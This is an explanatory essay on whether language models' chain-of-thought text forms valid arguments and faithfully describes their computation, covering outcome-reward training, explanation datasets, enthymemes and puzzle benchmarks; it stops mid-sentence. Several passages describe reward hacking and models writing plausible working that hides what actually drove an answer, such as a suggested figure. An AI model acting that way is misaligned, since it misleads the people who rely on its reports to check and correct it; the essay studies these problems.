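# Whether AI systems that explain themselves in human language also reason logically

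## Explanations, arguments and how a language model writes both

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. When people type a question, the newest models write out working, sometimes pages of it, before they give an answer. That working reads much like a person's reasoning. Readers can ask whether the reasoning is good, whether it has much to do with how the program reached its answer, and whether they can use it to check the program or predict what it will do next. Logic provides tools for answering the first question. The other two require experiments on the model or on its readers.

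Take a school problem: what is the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm? (The legs are the two sides that meet at the right angle.) Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, give a typical model's reply, which in shortened form goes like this:

1. The perimeter is the sum of the three sides.
2. The legs are 5 and 12, and the hypotenuse c is still missing.
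3. By Pythagoras' theorem, c² = 5² + 12² = 169.
4. So c = 13.
5. The perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30.

A reader can take these lines as an argument, meaning reasons to believe that the perimeter is 30. The reasons are good, and anybody can check them by working through them, no matter who or what wrote them. A reader can also take the lines as an explanation of why the model printed "30". Working through them doesn't test that explanation, because it is about what happened inside a machine.

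### From tokens to a chain of thought

Language models work on tokens, which are short strings such as a common word, a piece of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. Developers fix the list of possible tokens before training. The list for gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, has 201,088 entries, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

The model makes one forward pass to produce each token. The program turns each token of the text so far into a list of numbers (2,880 of them in gpt-oss-120b) and sends these lists through a stack of layers (36 in the same model). Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens and then transforms the lists by arithmetic with the model's parameters, which are numbers set during training. The model then computes a score for every entry in the vocabulary. The program converts the scores into probabilities, picks a token,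 usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and starts the next pass. This process, called autoregressive generation, continues until the model produces a special token that marks the end.

Current models are bigger but use the same procedure. The Chinese developer DeepSeek (2026) describes its DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as a 40-layer autoregressive model that uses 16 billion parameters for every token it writes. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* has 93 layers and uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters at a time.

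The model writes reasoning by the same procedure as any other text. The same kind of pass produces the "13" in line 4 of the triangle solution and the "30" in line 5. When the model reaches line 5, it can use both the written "13" and the numbers that the program stored during earlier passes to avoid recomputing them. Each pass involves a great deal of arithmetic but yields only one visible token, so the text records very little of the computation. The text can also be a useful part of that computation, because there are limits on what a single pass can work out.

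A chain of thought is the text a language model writes as working before its final answer. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) defines it similarly, as intermediate tokens that come before the answer and are not part of it. At first, people obtained such text by putting a phrase like "Let's think step by step" in the prompt. A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering, so it needs no such prompt. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the length ranges from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. The extra text improves accuracy. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 56.3% at its lowest reasoning setting and 95.8% at its highest on the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics contest for school students.

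Users of commercial models mostly don't see the chain of thought. OpenAI's programming interface does not return it. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for its Claude models, says that the visible "thinking" is a summary written by a different model and that no setting returns the original. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* recommends the same arrangement to developers who build chat products on the downloadable models, because the raw text may contain harmful content. So a customer who reads a model's "reasoning" is often reading another model's summary of it. If the original text misdescribes the computation, even a perfect summary will repeat the error.

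### Outcome reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a rule or grader scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) defines the usual version as 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

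The clearest published example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek (2025) trained without first showing it worked solutions to imitate. The prompt told the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. For each question the model wrote 16 outputs. A program checked the answers, by comparison with the known result in mathematics and by running test cases in programming. Each output i then received a number, its advantage, computed from its own reward and those of the other fifteen:

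$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Suppose twelve of the sixteen outputs for the triangle question end in 30, the right answer. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct output gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each of the others about −1.73. (DeepSeek also rewarded correct use of the tags, but a reward that all sixteen outputs receive raises the mean by the same amount and leaves the advantages unchanged.) Training then makes the twelve correct outputs more likely and the other four less likely.

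The advantage applies to the whole output, so an elegant derivation of 30 and a muddled one both get +0.58. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the main problem with training reasoning models this way is that one final reward has to supervise many tokens. The answer check also doesn't require the output to include any working. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) uses one training prompt that asks for reasoning before the answer and another that forbids any explanation, and a program can mark the answers just as easily in both cases.

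DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for correct answers and did not grade its reasoning, because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would hold the model back. It had also found that neural networks used as graders were open to reward hacking, in which a model learns to produce outputs that score well without being good. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of thought grew steadily longer, but they were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the follow-up model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language, which made the text more readable but slightly reduced performance.

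Developers now train models using more than a check of the final answer. DeepSeek (2026) trained its V4 models partly with reward models tailored to what counts as success in each field, and *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* proposes an additional reward for the factual accuracy of individual steps. Even so, a model that gives excellent answers may not have learned to write excellent working, so the working needs to be checked too.

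### Five properties and one triangle

An argument is valid if its conclusion cannot be false when its premises are true. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. If a model misreads the triangle's legs as 6 and 8 and correctly derives a perimeter of 24, the argument is valid but not sound. A reader can judge validity from the text alone, but judging soundness also requires checking the premises against the facts, which here are given in the question. Barez and colleagues use "sound" more loosely, for reasoning that meets whatever standards apply to it, logical or legal.

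An explanation is plausible if it convinces a reader, and faithful if it correctly describes what caused the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, pointed out that either property can occur without the other. Their example is a system with an extra component that has learned from human-written explanations to justify the main model's decisions. Its explanations will sound right because it learned to produce ones like those people write, but nothing ensures that they describe what caused the decision. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible even when the answer is wrong. Barez and colleagues divide faithfulness into four conditions.

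Text is legible if a human reader can follow it. Legibility is easy to confuse with faithfulness, because clearly written steps give readers a strong impression that they are seeing how the model reached its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) examines this confusion by comparing how important the steps of a chain of thought seem with how important they are to the model's output.

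Small changes to the triangle example pull these properties apart.

Suppose the user adds "my teacher says it's 30" to the question, and the model would have answered with whatever number the teacher gave, but it still writes the five lines above word for word. The text is valid, sound, legible and convincing, but it is wrong as an explanation because the remark determined the answer. Rereading the lines would not reveal this, so one would have to change the remark to "my teacher says it's 32" and see whether the answer changes. Barez and colleagues describe a cruder case, in which the bad arithmetic is at least visible in the text. The prompt contains the false sum 5 + 12 + 13 = 32, and a model may copy it into its last step without mentioning where it came from.

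If the question stays the same but line 4 reads "So c = 16" while line 5 still adds 5, 12 and 13 to get 30, the answer is right but the text is invalid. A reader who followed the text exactly would get 33. The 13 came from something the text does not mention. An outcome reward gives this output the same +0.58 as the correct derivation.

A solution can be logically valid but hard to follow. Suppose the whole solution is "P² − 34P + 120 = 0 and P > 17, so P = 30", where P is the perimeter. This follows from the question, because the hypotenuse is P − 17, so (P − 17)² = 169, and of the two solutions, 4 and 30, only 30 exceeds 17. Someone comfortable with algebra can reconstruct that reasoning in a minute or two, but many other people can't. If a program expanded the same line until every multiplication was derived from the basic axioms of arithmetic, the result would be a long formal proof that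 a computer could verify but hardly anyone would want to read.

The last change is to one word of the question, which is now about a right triangle with *sides* of 5 cm and 12 cm. Most readers would probably still accept the original five lines, but they now depend on a premise that the question does not provide, that both given sides are legs. If the 12 cm side is the hypotenuse, the third side is √119, about 10.9 cm, and the perimeter is about 27.9 cm. The argument from the question to a perimeter of 30 cm is therefore invalid. The text may well be faithful, though. If the model did treat both sides as legs, the text accurately describes its mistake, which is useful to a developer.

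### Who relies on the text

Which property matters depends on what the reader wants to do. Barez and colleagues discuss a model that reaches a correct diagnosis by matching the patient to similar cases in its training data, then justifies it from textbook medicine. A doctor can check the textbook argument against the patient, and if it is sound, the diagnosis has real support. A hospital deciding whether to use the system on its next thousand patients needs to know what the diagnoses depend on, because a good argument that played no part in producing them could hide a systematic error. Engineers have the same need. In another of the paper's hypothetical cases, a self-driving car detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign. The written reasoning lists no obstacles ahead, so the engineers look for the wrong fault.

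Barez and colleagues counted how often researchers rely on chains of thought in this second way. They searched a public archive for research papers of at least eight pages whose abstracts contained "CoT", "chain-of-thought" or "chain-based reasoning", and kept the 1,000 most recent, dated from 30 April 2024 to 5 June 2025. They used a language model, GPT-4o, to sort the papers into five levels. They gave it up to 12,000 characters from each paper, taken from the abstract, the start of the introduction, the conclusion and limitations, and the text around any sentence with words about interpretability or transparency. They assigned papers with no such words directly to the lowest level.

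GPT-4o placed a paper in one of the two highest levels if proof that chains of thought do not reflect the model's computation would invalidate a method, measurement or safety argument in it. This applied to 21.7% of the papers. In 18.6%, the proof would invalidate part of the method, and in 3.1%, a case for safety or deployment. A further 15.2% presented chains of thought to readers as explanations but did not otherwise rely on them. The share in the two highest levels was higher in fields where errors can do serious harm, though the samples are small: 14 of 35 medical papers (40%), 14 of 37 on autonomous robots, and 3 of 13 in law and finance.

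The overall figure is probably too high. When Barez and colleagues classified 100 randomly chosen papers by hand, without seeing GPT-4o's labels, the two agreed to within one level on 80. But GPT-4o had put ten papers in the top two levels that the human annotator had not. At its overall rate it would have put about 22 of the hundred there, so the annotator rejected something like half of them. (GPT-4o may have missed some papers too, which would push the other way.)

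Most of the disagreements concerned papers that use the chain of thought in their method, for instance as a reward signal, but make no direct claim about interpretability. The instructions to GPT-4o contributed to these disagreements by listing "rewarding or verifying individual reasoning steps" as an example of depending on faithfulness. A method that rewards correct steps needs to tell valid steps from invalid ones, but it could work even if those steps had no influence on the answer.

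## Whether a convincing explanation is a valid argument

To reward a model for valid steps, a developer must first be able to recognise them. This is harder in ordinary prose than in the triangle problem, because people explaining something leave out what they expect the listener to know. An explanation with such omissions still succeeds if its audience understands why the answer is right, but every step of a proof must follow from the premises and earlier steps, without relying on the reader's background knowledge.

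How much an explanation can leave out depends on its audience. *WorldTree* (Jansen, Wainwright and colleagues, 2018), a collection of explained science questions from American elementary schools, illustrates this with a question about what would best help a tree survive the heat of a forest fire, to which the answer is thick bark. A science teacher may only need to hear that bark is a protective covering. A fourth-grade student may also need to hear that thicker things resist damage better, and a five-year-old that fire harms trees and that protecting something means preventing harm. Below that come first principles, such as that protecting a living thing is good for its survival. The explanations in *WorldTree* were meant to fall between the five-year-old's level and first principles. Going deeper would have required the writers to list too much background knowledge.

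A formal proof must state every step, including those that English speakers don't need spelled out. The sentence "A smiling woman is playing the violin in front of a turquoise background" implies that a woman is playing an instrument. A person explained this with "A violin is an instrument." *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2024) shows the same reasoning written for Isabelle, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof. The explanation becomes the rule that, for every x, if x is a violin, then x is an instrument. The proof drops the smile and the background, applies the rule to the thing the woman is playing, and concludes that there is a woman, an instrument and an event of playing that connects them.

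Completeness can even make an explanation worse. *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching* gives the example of explaining why a team lost the Super Bowl. A play-by-play account would be believable but unsatisfying, and so would "because they scored fewer points", although the defeat follows from the score.

Philosophers call an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion an enthymeme. Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, use the example "the weather report predicts rain, so you should take an umbrella". The forecast (r) alone doesn't entail the advice (u), because r could be true and u false, for instance for somebody who is staying at home. If the speaker adds r → u ("if the report predicts rain, you should take an umbrella"), the argument becomes valid.

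### Human explanations translated into logic

In *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, Valentino, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas (2021) examined explanations that other researchers use as models of good reasoning to train and grade systems. They sampled 100 explanations from each of three collections.

The WorldTree project's own annotators put together its explanations, which contain about six sentences on average. *QASC* (Khot, Clark and colleagues, 2019) describes a set of 9,980 science questions with eight options each. Crowd workers started with one fact they were given, searched a large collection of sentences for a second fact to combine with it, and wrote a question based on the combination. The two facts are the explanation. For *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), crowd workers read pairs of sentences like the ones about the violinist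 and explained in writing why the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Valentino and colleagues used only pairs where the second sentence was supposed to follow.

They first listed the premises and conclusion of each example. In e-SNLI, the first sentence of the pair counted as a premise alongside the explanation. In the multiple-choice sets, the conclusion was the question with the right answer filled in. They then translated everything into first-order logic, a formal language with symbols for "and", "not", "if … then", "for all" and "there is". Finally, an annotator decided whether the premises entailed the conclusion and put the explanation in one of five classes. The percentages were as follows.

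| Class | e-SNLI | WorldTree | QASC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, every premise needed | 31.37 | 12.24 | 17.65 | 20.42 |
| Valid, some premises redundant | 31.37 | 26.53 | 7.84 | 21.91 |
| Missing a plausible premise | 17.65 | 38.78 | 21.57 | 26.00 |
| Logical error | 9.80 | 6.12 | 17.65 | 11.19 |
| No discernible argument | 9.80 | 16.33 | 35.29 | 20.47 |

On average, then, 42.33% of the explanations were valid. The share was 62.74% in e-SNLI, 38.77% in WorldTree and 25.49% in QASC. (The paper's discussion gives 62.74% as the share of *invalid* explanations in QASC, but its table puts that share at 74.51%.)

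The violin explanation is valid and needs all its premises. An explanation with a redundant premise often just repeats the conclusion. In one example, the premise is that four people are bandaging a head wound, the conclusion is that people are bandaging an injured head, and the explanation is "People are bandaging an injured head wound."

One of the logical errors comes from a QASC question about which group of animals chordates belong to. The official answer is vertebrates, on the grounds that chordates have a closed circulatory system and so do vertebrates. But two groups can share a feature without one belonging to the other. Earthworms have closed circulation too. (The answer is also the wrong way round, since vertebrates are a subgroup of chordates.)

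Another QASC question is what plants require for reproduction, and the official answer is animals. The explanation is that plants require seed dispersal and that animals probably disperse seeds. Valentino and colleagues could not discern an argument in this explanation. They found neither a simple logical error nor an obvious missing premise that would make it valid.

These figures are given to two decimal places, but the samples are too small for that precision. A sample of 100 explanations can't yield 12.24%. The percentages match counts out of 49 for WorldTree and 51 for each of the others, which makes 64 valid explanations out of 151. For a simple random sample of that size, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points, so the claim that most such explanations are invalid only just holds. Two annotators also classified the same 20 examples from each collection and chose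 the same class for only about 72%. Some of the disagreements may have been between the two valid classes, which would not affect the total, but Valentino and colleagues don't break them down.

Still, the figures would have to be far off for gaps and mistakes to be rare. Camburu and colleagues graded 1,000 of their own e-SNLI explanations by ordinary human marking, with partial credit for incomplete ones, and put the error rate at 19.55% for pairs where the second sentence follows from the first. Valentino and colleagues found 37.25% of the explanations for such pairs invalid.

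They also checked whether the explanations in the multiple-choice sets gave a reason to prefer the right option. In 26.53% of the WorldTree examples and 49.02% of the QASC examples, more than one option was plausible and the explanation did not rule out the others. The plant question has this problem because its wrong options include energy, nutrients and sunlight. Some of QASC's wrong options were added automatically to make the questions harder for language models, and this sometimes produced a second reasonable answer.

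Readers may care about the alternatives even when they already know them. Paul Grice, a philosopher of language, held that speakers should not offer causes that they think the listener knows. But *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust*, a study of apps that suggest diagnoses, indicates that an app may need to tell users it has considered the diseases they already have in mind.

### The bean plants

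A longer example from WorldTree shows how an explanation can look complete and still have two holes in it. Students are studying bean plants, and the question is which trait changes in the environment do *not* affect: leaf color, seed type, bean production or plant height. The answer is seed type. The explanation consists of six facts, here slightly reworded:

1. A plant's type of seed is an inherited characteristic.
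2. Inherited characteristics are the opposite of acquired ones.
3. An organism's environment affects its acquired characteristics.
4. A plant is an organism.
5. A bean plant is a plant.
6. "Trait" means the same as "characteristic".

Facts 4 to 6 only make the others applicable to the traits of bean plants. Write s for a bean plant's seed type and w for any trait. Let I(w) mean that the trait is inherited, A(w) that it is acquired, E(w) that the environment affects it, and C(w) that a *change* in the environment affects it. (Valentino and colleagues use longer formulas, in which each case of affecting is an event with a cause and a thing affected.) With ¬ for "not", the first three facts are

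$$I(s), \qquad I(w) \to \neg A(w), \qquad A(w) \to E(w)$$

and the conclusion is ¬C(s).

Facts 1 and 2 give ¬A(s): seed type is not acquired. There the derivation stops, because fact 3 concerns only acquired characteristics. If the environment affected every trait, inherited or acquired, all six facts could be true and a change in the weather could still alter a plant's seed type. Most readers probably don't notice, because they take fact 3 to mean that the environment affects *only* acquired characteristics. That reverses the arrow:

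$$E(w) \to A(w)$$

Valentino and colleagues accept this reading because the direction of everyday generalisations is often unclear. This reading yields ¬E(s), meaning the environment does not affect seed type.

But the question was about changes in the environment. Logic alone leaves room for a trait that the environment doesn't affect but a sudden change in it does. The missing premise is that whatever a change in the environment affects, the environment affects:

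$$C(w) \to E(w)$$

Now ¬C(s) follows from ¬E(s), and the argument is valid. Valentino and colleagues classified the original as "missing a plausible premise", because WorldTree often includes general principles of this kind and its annotators had apparently forgotten this one. The direction of the implication is easy to get wrong here too. One example of a reasonable premise in the paper's introduction to this class is "If x affects y, then a change to x affects y", which is E(w) → C(w) and would not make the argument valid.

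The repair makes the argument valid, but not sound. Gregor Mendel's tall and short peas inherited their difference in height, but drought stunts a pea plant whatever it inherited. So the environment affects at least one inherited characteristic, and either fact 2 or the new reading of fact 3 is false as a general rule. A teacher might well overlook this at school level.

### What the gaps say about writers and models

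These explanations don't show that the people who wrote them could not reason, because nobody had asked them for proofs. Jansen and colleagues deliberately stopped short of first principles, Camburu and colleagues told workers to concentrate on what was not obvious, and QASC allowed exactly two facts. QASC workers also had to write questions that misled at least one of two automatic systems, with a bonus for misleading both, so they had a reason to care about difficulty. Someone who left out the premise about environmental change could probably have supplied it on request. To find out, researchers would have to ask the explainers to complete their arguments or judge their validity, and Valentino and colleagues did neither. The logical errors are better evidence of bad reasoning than the missing premises, but they made up only about a ninth of the total.

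The study does support a conclusion about what people accept. Khot and colleagues describe the combined fact in each QASC example as entailed by the other two, and the collection came to be used as a standard of good explanation. They had five crowd workers try each question and dropped it if two or more got it wrong or thought it unanswerable, but this tested only the answer, not the argument. In *On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference*, Jansen, Smith and colleagues (2021) had science teachers rate individual WorldTree facts. The teachers considered 98.5% of the facts in the explanations relevant. They also found about 18 other relevant facts per question, while the explanations averaged six facts. Teachers can evidently find every sentence of an explanation relevant even when the sentences together don't prove the answer.

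An explanation's form can also make it more convincing. *Tautological formal explanations* gives the example that the archaeologist Heinrich Schliemann spoke 15 or more languages because he was a polyglot. Participants found explanations like this less unsatisfactory than open tautologies, whether or not they knew what a label such as "polyglot" meant.

Models trained on such collections also learn from their gaps. Jhamtani and Clark (2020), in *Learning to Explain*, trained a classifier to separate valid chains of reasoning from invalid ones, and counted every original QASC explanation as valid. They used "valid" loosely, to mean that a person would reasonably draw the conclusion from the chain. One of their examples is that static electricity can cause sparks and sparks can start a forest fire, so static electricity can cause a forest fire. The conclusion is reasonable but doesn't follow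 logically, because the sparks from static electricity might all be too weak to start a fire. A classifier trained this way learns to recognise what crowd workers find reasonable, so a high score from it doesn't guarantee logical validity.

Whether the gaps do harm depends partly on what the learner already knows. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tested this with worked mathematical solutions, from which human experts often omit steps they consider trivial. Removing steps from the training solutions reduced the trained models' accuracy by up to 27.83%. Using a separately trained model to find and fill existing gaps raised average accuracy by up to 5.87 percentage points. For one model, adding steps where the gaps were raised accuracy by 3.39 points, while adding them in random places raised it by 0.64. The models were small, with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. The tests scored only the answers, not the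 steps, so the results show that gaps can hinder learning but not that they teach a model to argue invalidly.

### How much a reader may fill in

Valentino and colleagues read the bean-plant explanation by the principle of charity, the rule that a critic should put an argument in its strongest reasonable form before judging it. The rule needs a limit, because there is a repair that works for every argument. Jacquette, in *Charity and the Reiteration Problem for Enthymemes* (1996), demonstrates it on "Roses are red, so violets are blue." Add the premise "If roses are red, then violets are blue", and the argument is valid. In general, an argument from premises P₁ to Pₙ to a conclusion C becomes valid with the addition of

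$$(P_1 \land \dots \land P_n) \to C$$

where ∧ means "and". The philosopher Trudy Govier objects in *The Problem of Missing Premises* that if critics always complete arguments until they are valid, there are no fallacies left, only false premises. Nor can they always find a better repair easily. Govier takes two short inferences about common sense in Voltaire's time, adds five harmless premises, and still isn't sure that the result is valid.

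Some explanations in e-SNLI consist only of the all-purpose repair used on the umbrella argument, a claim that the premise implies the conclusion. To explain why a man leaning over a pickup truck is touching it, one worker wrote that leaning over it "implies that he is touching it". That claim makes the argument valid, even though a man can lean over a truck without touching it. Camburu and colleagues treated explanations that only joined the two whole sentences with "implies" as uninformative and had them rewritten.

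Jacquette allows the all-purpose premise because some arguments do depend on one, but ranks it as the least charitable repair, to use when the others have failed. Requiring every inference to be written down doesn't solve the problem either, because at some point a reader has to draw the conclusion without another premise. In Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), the Tortoise accepts two premises but not the conclusion. Achilles adds a third premise, that if the first two are true the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise accepts that as well and asks for a fourth premise to connect the first three to the conclusion, and so on without end.

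A charitable reading can also misrepresent the writer. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) discusses a tweet by someone who refuses a COVID vaccine because they would like to have babies some day. The missing premise is evidently that the vaccine prevents this. A critic who supplied a true premise instead would produce a better argument than the one in the tweet. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) warns of the opposite risk, a straw man, in which the critic supplies a sillier premise than the writer meant. A teaching page from Lander University gives the example "Mary does well because she pays attention." The premise that would make this valid, that all attentive people do well, is false, so the page recommends treating the argument as one that makes its conclusion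 probable.

*Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic* (Weir, Sanders and colleagues, 2024) sets out a scheme for scoring arguments. Annotators scored each premise for relevance and redundancy, and for truth in part of the material. They then scored from 1 to 5 whether the premises together were sufficient to support the conclusion. An argument could still get a 4 if the missing information was too minor to bother an ordinary reader. Guided by more than 30 written conditions, annotators agreed on 79% of items, compared with 70% and 61% in two earlier collections with vaguer instructions. Only 27% of roughly 1,000 arguments, all written by GPT-4 and ChatGPT, scored 4 or 5 for sufficiency.

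A reader who knows the subject better than the language model may also fill a gap in its text without noticing, as in the version of the triangle problem that gives two "sides" instead of two legs. Having another model fill the gaps doesn't remove the problem. Feng and Hunter gave a model a premise and a claim and asked for two short chains of reasoning, one leading to the claim and one leading to something neutral or contradictory. A model that can write both chains will often fill the gap in a bad argument too. Anyone who fills a gap therefore has to write down the added premise and check it like the others. In the triangle problem, that means seeing whether the question calls the 12 cm side a leg.

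## What it takes to reason logically

Most of the explanations that people wrote for WorldTree and QASC were invalid as written, but the writers could presumably reason. Someone can also produce a valid argument without reasoning, by copying out a proof. Whether a language model reasons logically therefore depends partly on what "reasoning logically" means.

On the *product standard*, a system reasons logically if it reliably gives valid arguments, however it produces them. On the *process standard*, it must also reach its conclusions because they follow from the premises. A student who always copies from the best mathematician in the class meets only the product standard, which would become clear if the student had to work alone.

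People accept conclusions "because they follow" if they would give up a conclusion when its proof failed. The proof can come after the conclusion, since mathematicians often guess a result and prove it later. Researchers can test a model in a similar way, by changing the premises so that the conclusion no longer follows. The model that repeats whatever perimeter the teacher suggests would fail this test, since it would answer 32 as readily as 30.

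### Levels of evidence

Most published tests of reasoning only count right answers. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue that such counts can't distinguish reasoning from weaker abilities. One of their examples is a multiple-choice question about Sammy, who wants to go where the people are. A model can pick the correct answer, "populated areas", from the five options just because "people" and "populated" tend to appear together. The researchers reserve the word "reasoning" for a search that chooses each step based on the previous steps and stops when it reaches the goal.

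Some researchers grade the evidence for a claim that a model reasons. Level 0 evidence consists only of final answers. Level 1 adds the chain of thought or some other record of the working, but nobody checks it. At Level 2, a program or a grader checks every step, and researchers report two numbers. The step validity rate (SVR) is the share of steps that pass in each solution, averaged over all solutions. The verified solution rate (VSR) is the share of solutions with no failed steps.

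If ten solutions each have four valid steps and one bad one, their SVR is 0.8 and their VSR is 0. VSR is the relevant measure for the product standard, because a single bad step makes an argument invalid.

A copied proof would pass Level 2, so Level 2 doesn't reach the process standard. To test for that standard, Nwadike and colleagues recommend an extra check "whenever feasible", which is to change a step that ought to matter and see whether the answer changes as expected. This shows whether the answer depends on the written steps. But a model could validly deduce the answer internally and write steps that had no influence on it. Such a model would fail the test and still meet the process standard. Changing the question avoids this problem, because the answer ought to change whether the model reasons internally or in its written steps.

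### The argument from imitation

Some critics think that no amount of valid text would show that a language model reasons, because the model only imitates reasoning. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, give a careful version of this argument that mainly concerns abduction, the inference from an observation to a likely explanation. For example, someone who sees a wet lawn may infer that it probably rained. This inference is not valid, since somebody may have run a sprinkler, but people rely on abduction constantly. In the paper's view, a language model has a "stochastic core" and an "abductive appearance", and it doesn't follow the rules of logic either.

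The argument starts from the premise that developers train language models to produce likely text, meaning text that resembles what people write. This describes the first stage of training, but reasoning models also go through reinforcement learning. When DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for right answers, the model drifted into a mixture of English and Chinese that hardly anyone would write. Floridi and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They point out that GPT-5.1, a reasoning model, still produces one token after another, and that its hidden working consists of more tokens. That is true, but it doesn't make the text likely in the sense the argument needs, because rewarding right answers changes the probabilities to favour whatever leads to them.

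Floridi and colleagues argue that likely text resembles reasoning because so much human writing records reasoning. They imagine a user who asks why a car might not start on a cold morning. The model suggests a weak battery or thick oil, then adds that "based on your description" the battery is more likely. The user had described only the cold, so the model had no basis for that choice and used the phrase because mechanics talk that way.

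An echo of this kind works for common questions but should fail where there is nothing to echo. Yet AI systems have found computer-checked proofs that settled open problems in mathematics, where there was no worked solution to copy. A proof checker rejects text that merely resembles a proof, so models can produce more than resemblance. These proofs are evidence against an earlier comparison by Floridi and colleagues, who likened a model that beats people at a test to a student who has seen many worked solutions but is lost when a problem has an unfamiliar twist. The proofs don't show that the same systems argue validly about everything.

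The remaining premise, that resemblance is not inference, is plainly right, as the copying student shows. But it doesn't follow that language models don't infer. The argument is missing a premise, that training on likely text produces *nothing but* resemblance. Adding it makes the argument valid, but it is the very claim in dispute. A training target specifies what a system's output should be like without specifying what the system has to compute to produce it, and sometimes the only way to continue a text correctly is to work out what logically follows from it.

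Writing one token at a time does not prevent a system from inferring, either. Nwadike and colleagues cite a proof that an idealised transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can carry out any computation if it may write as many intermediate tokens as the computation has steps. Searching for a logical proof is such a computation. The result concerns what these networks could do with suitable parameters and does not establish what any real model does.

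Floridi and colleagues also argue that models have no contact with the world and no independent check on truth. This is a stronger reason for doubt, but it bears on soundness more than on validity. A person who has never seen a penguin can still judge whether a conclusion about penguins follows from two premises about them.

All that remains of the imitation argument is the prediction that a system that mostly echoes familiar text should do worse as problems get less like that text, even when the logic stays the same. Researchers have tested this with increasingly long puzzles and with arguments with absurd content.

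### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, a team at Apple seemed to confirm the prediction for puzzles. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues gave reasoning models four puzzles that they could gradually make harder. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks take 31 moves and ten take 1,023. A simulator checked each of the models' moves.

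Beyond a certain problem size, accuracy fell to zero for every model. Close to that size, the models also started to write less working, even though they had room for more and a search should produce more as the problem grows.

Critics soon found problems with the test. Alex Lawsen pointed out that the models had to print every move of the tower puzzle, so large puzzles ran into output length limits. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves instead, models solved the tower with 15 disks. In the river-crossing puzzles, pairs of people had to cross in a small boat under restrictions on who may be left with whom. These puzzles have no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, but the simulator counted the impossible ones as failures by the model.

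Neither objection applies to one result. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the tower with five disks but failed a river crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in only 11 moves. The Apple team suspected that the web contains few examples of river crossings that large. If so, the imitation argument was roughly right about that model and that puzzle.

The finding is now mostly of historical interest. Later in 2025, Meyerson and colleagues, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used language models to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Each call to a model chose only one move, and several calls voted on each move. The prompt supplied the strategy, so the result shows that models can follow a rule accurately for over a million moves but doesn't show that they can find the rule themselves.

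### Believable conclusions

Absurd content makes for a cleaner test than length does, because logic gives an exact answer to how much content should matter: not at all. The usual material is the syllogism, an argument with two premises and a conclusion that together relate three terms. Here is one, slightly shortened:

- Not all canines are fish.
- No fish are mammals.
- Therefore every canine is a mammal.

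The conclusion is true and the premises are true, but the argument is invalid. Replacing "canine" with "lizard" leaves both premises true and makes the conclusion false. Compare:

- Some fish are penguins.
- All penguins are birds.
- Therefore some birds are fish.

This is nonsense from the first line, and it is valid. If some fish really were penguins, those fish would be birds.

People tend to accept arguments like the first and reject arguments like the second, and so do language models. Psychologists have studied this tendency in people since at least the 1980s. The content effect is the degree to which judgements of validity depend on whether the conclusion is believable instead of on the argument's form. It is a particular problem for the process standard, since a system that accepts a conclusion because it is believable isn't accepting it because it follows from the premises. But if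 a content effect proved that models can't reason at all, it would prove the same about people.

SemEval, a series of competitions in which research teams run their systems on the same language data, devoted a 2026 task to the effect. The organisers wrote valid and invalid syllogisms, with believable and unbelievable examples of each, and teams had to say which were valid. The training set had 960 English items, labelled for both validity and believability. Other versions of the task added irrelevant premises, which the system had to pick out, or used twelve languages, including German and Telugu.

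If A is the percentage of right answers in a group, the total content effect is the average of four gaps:

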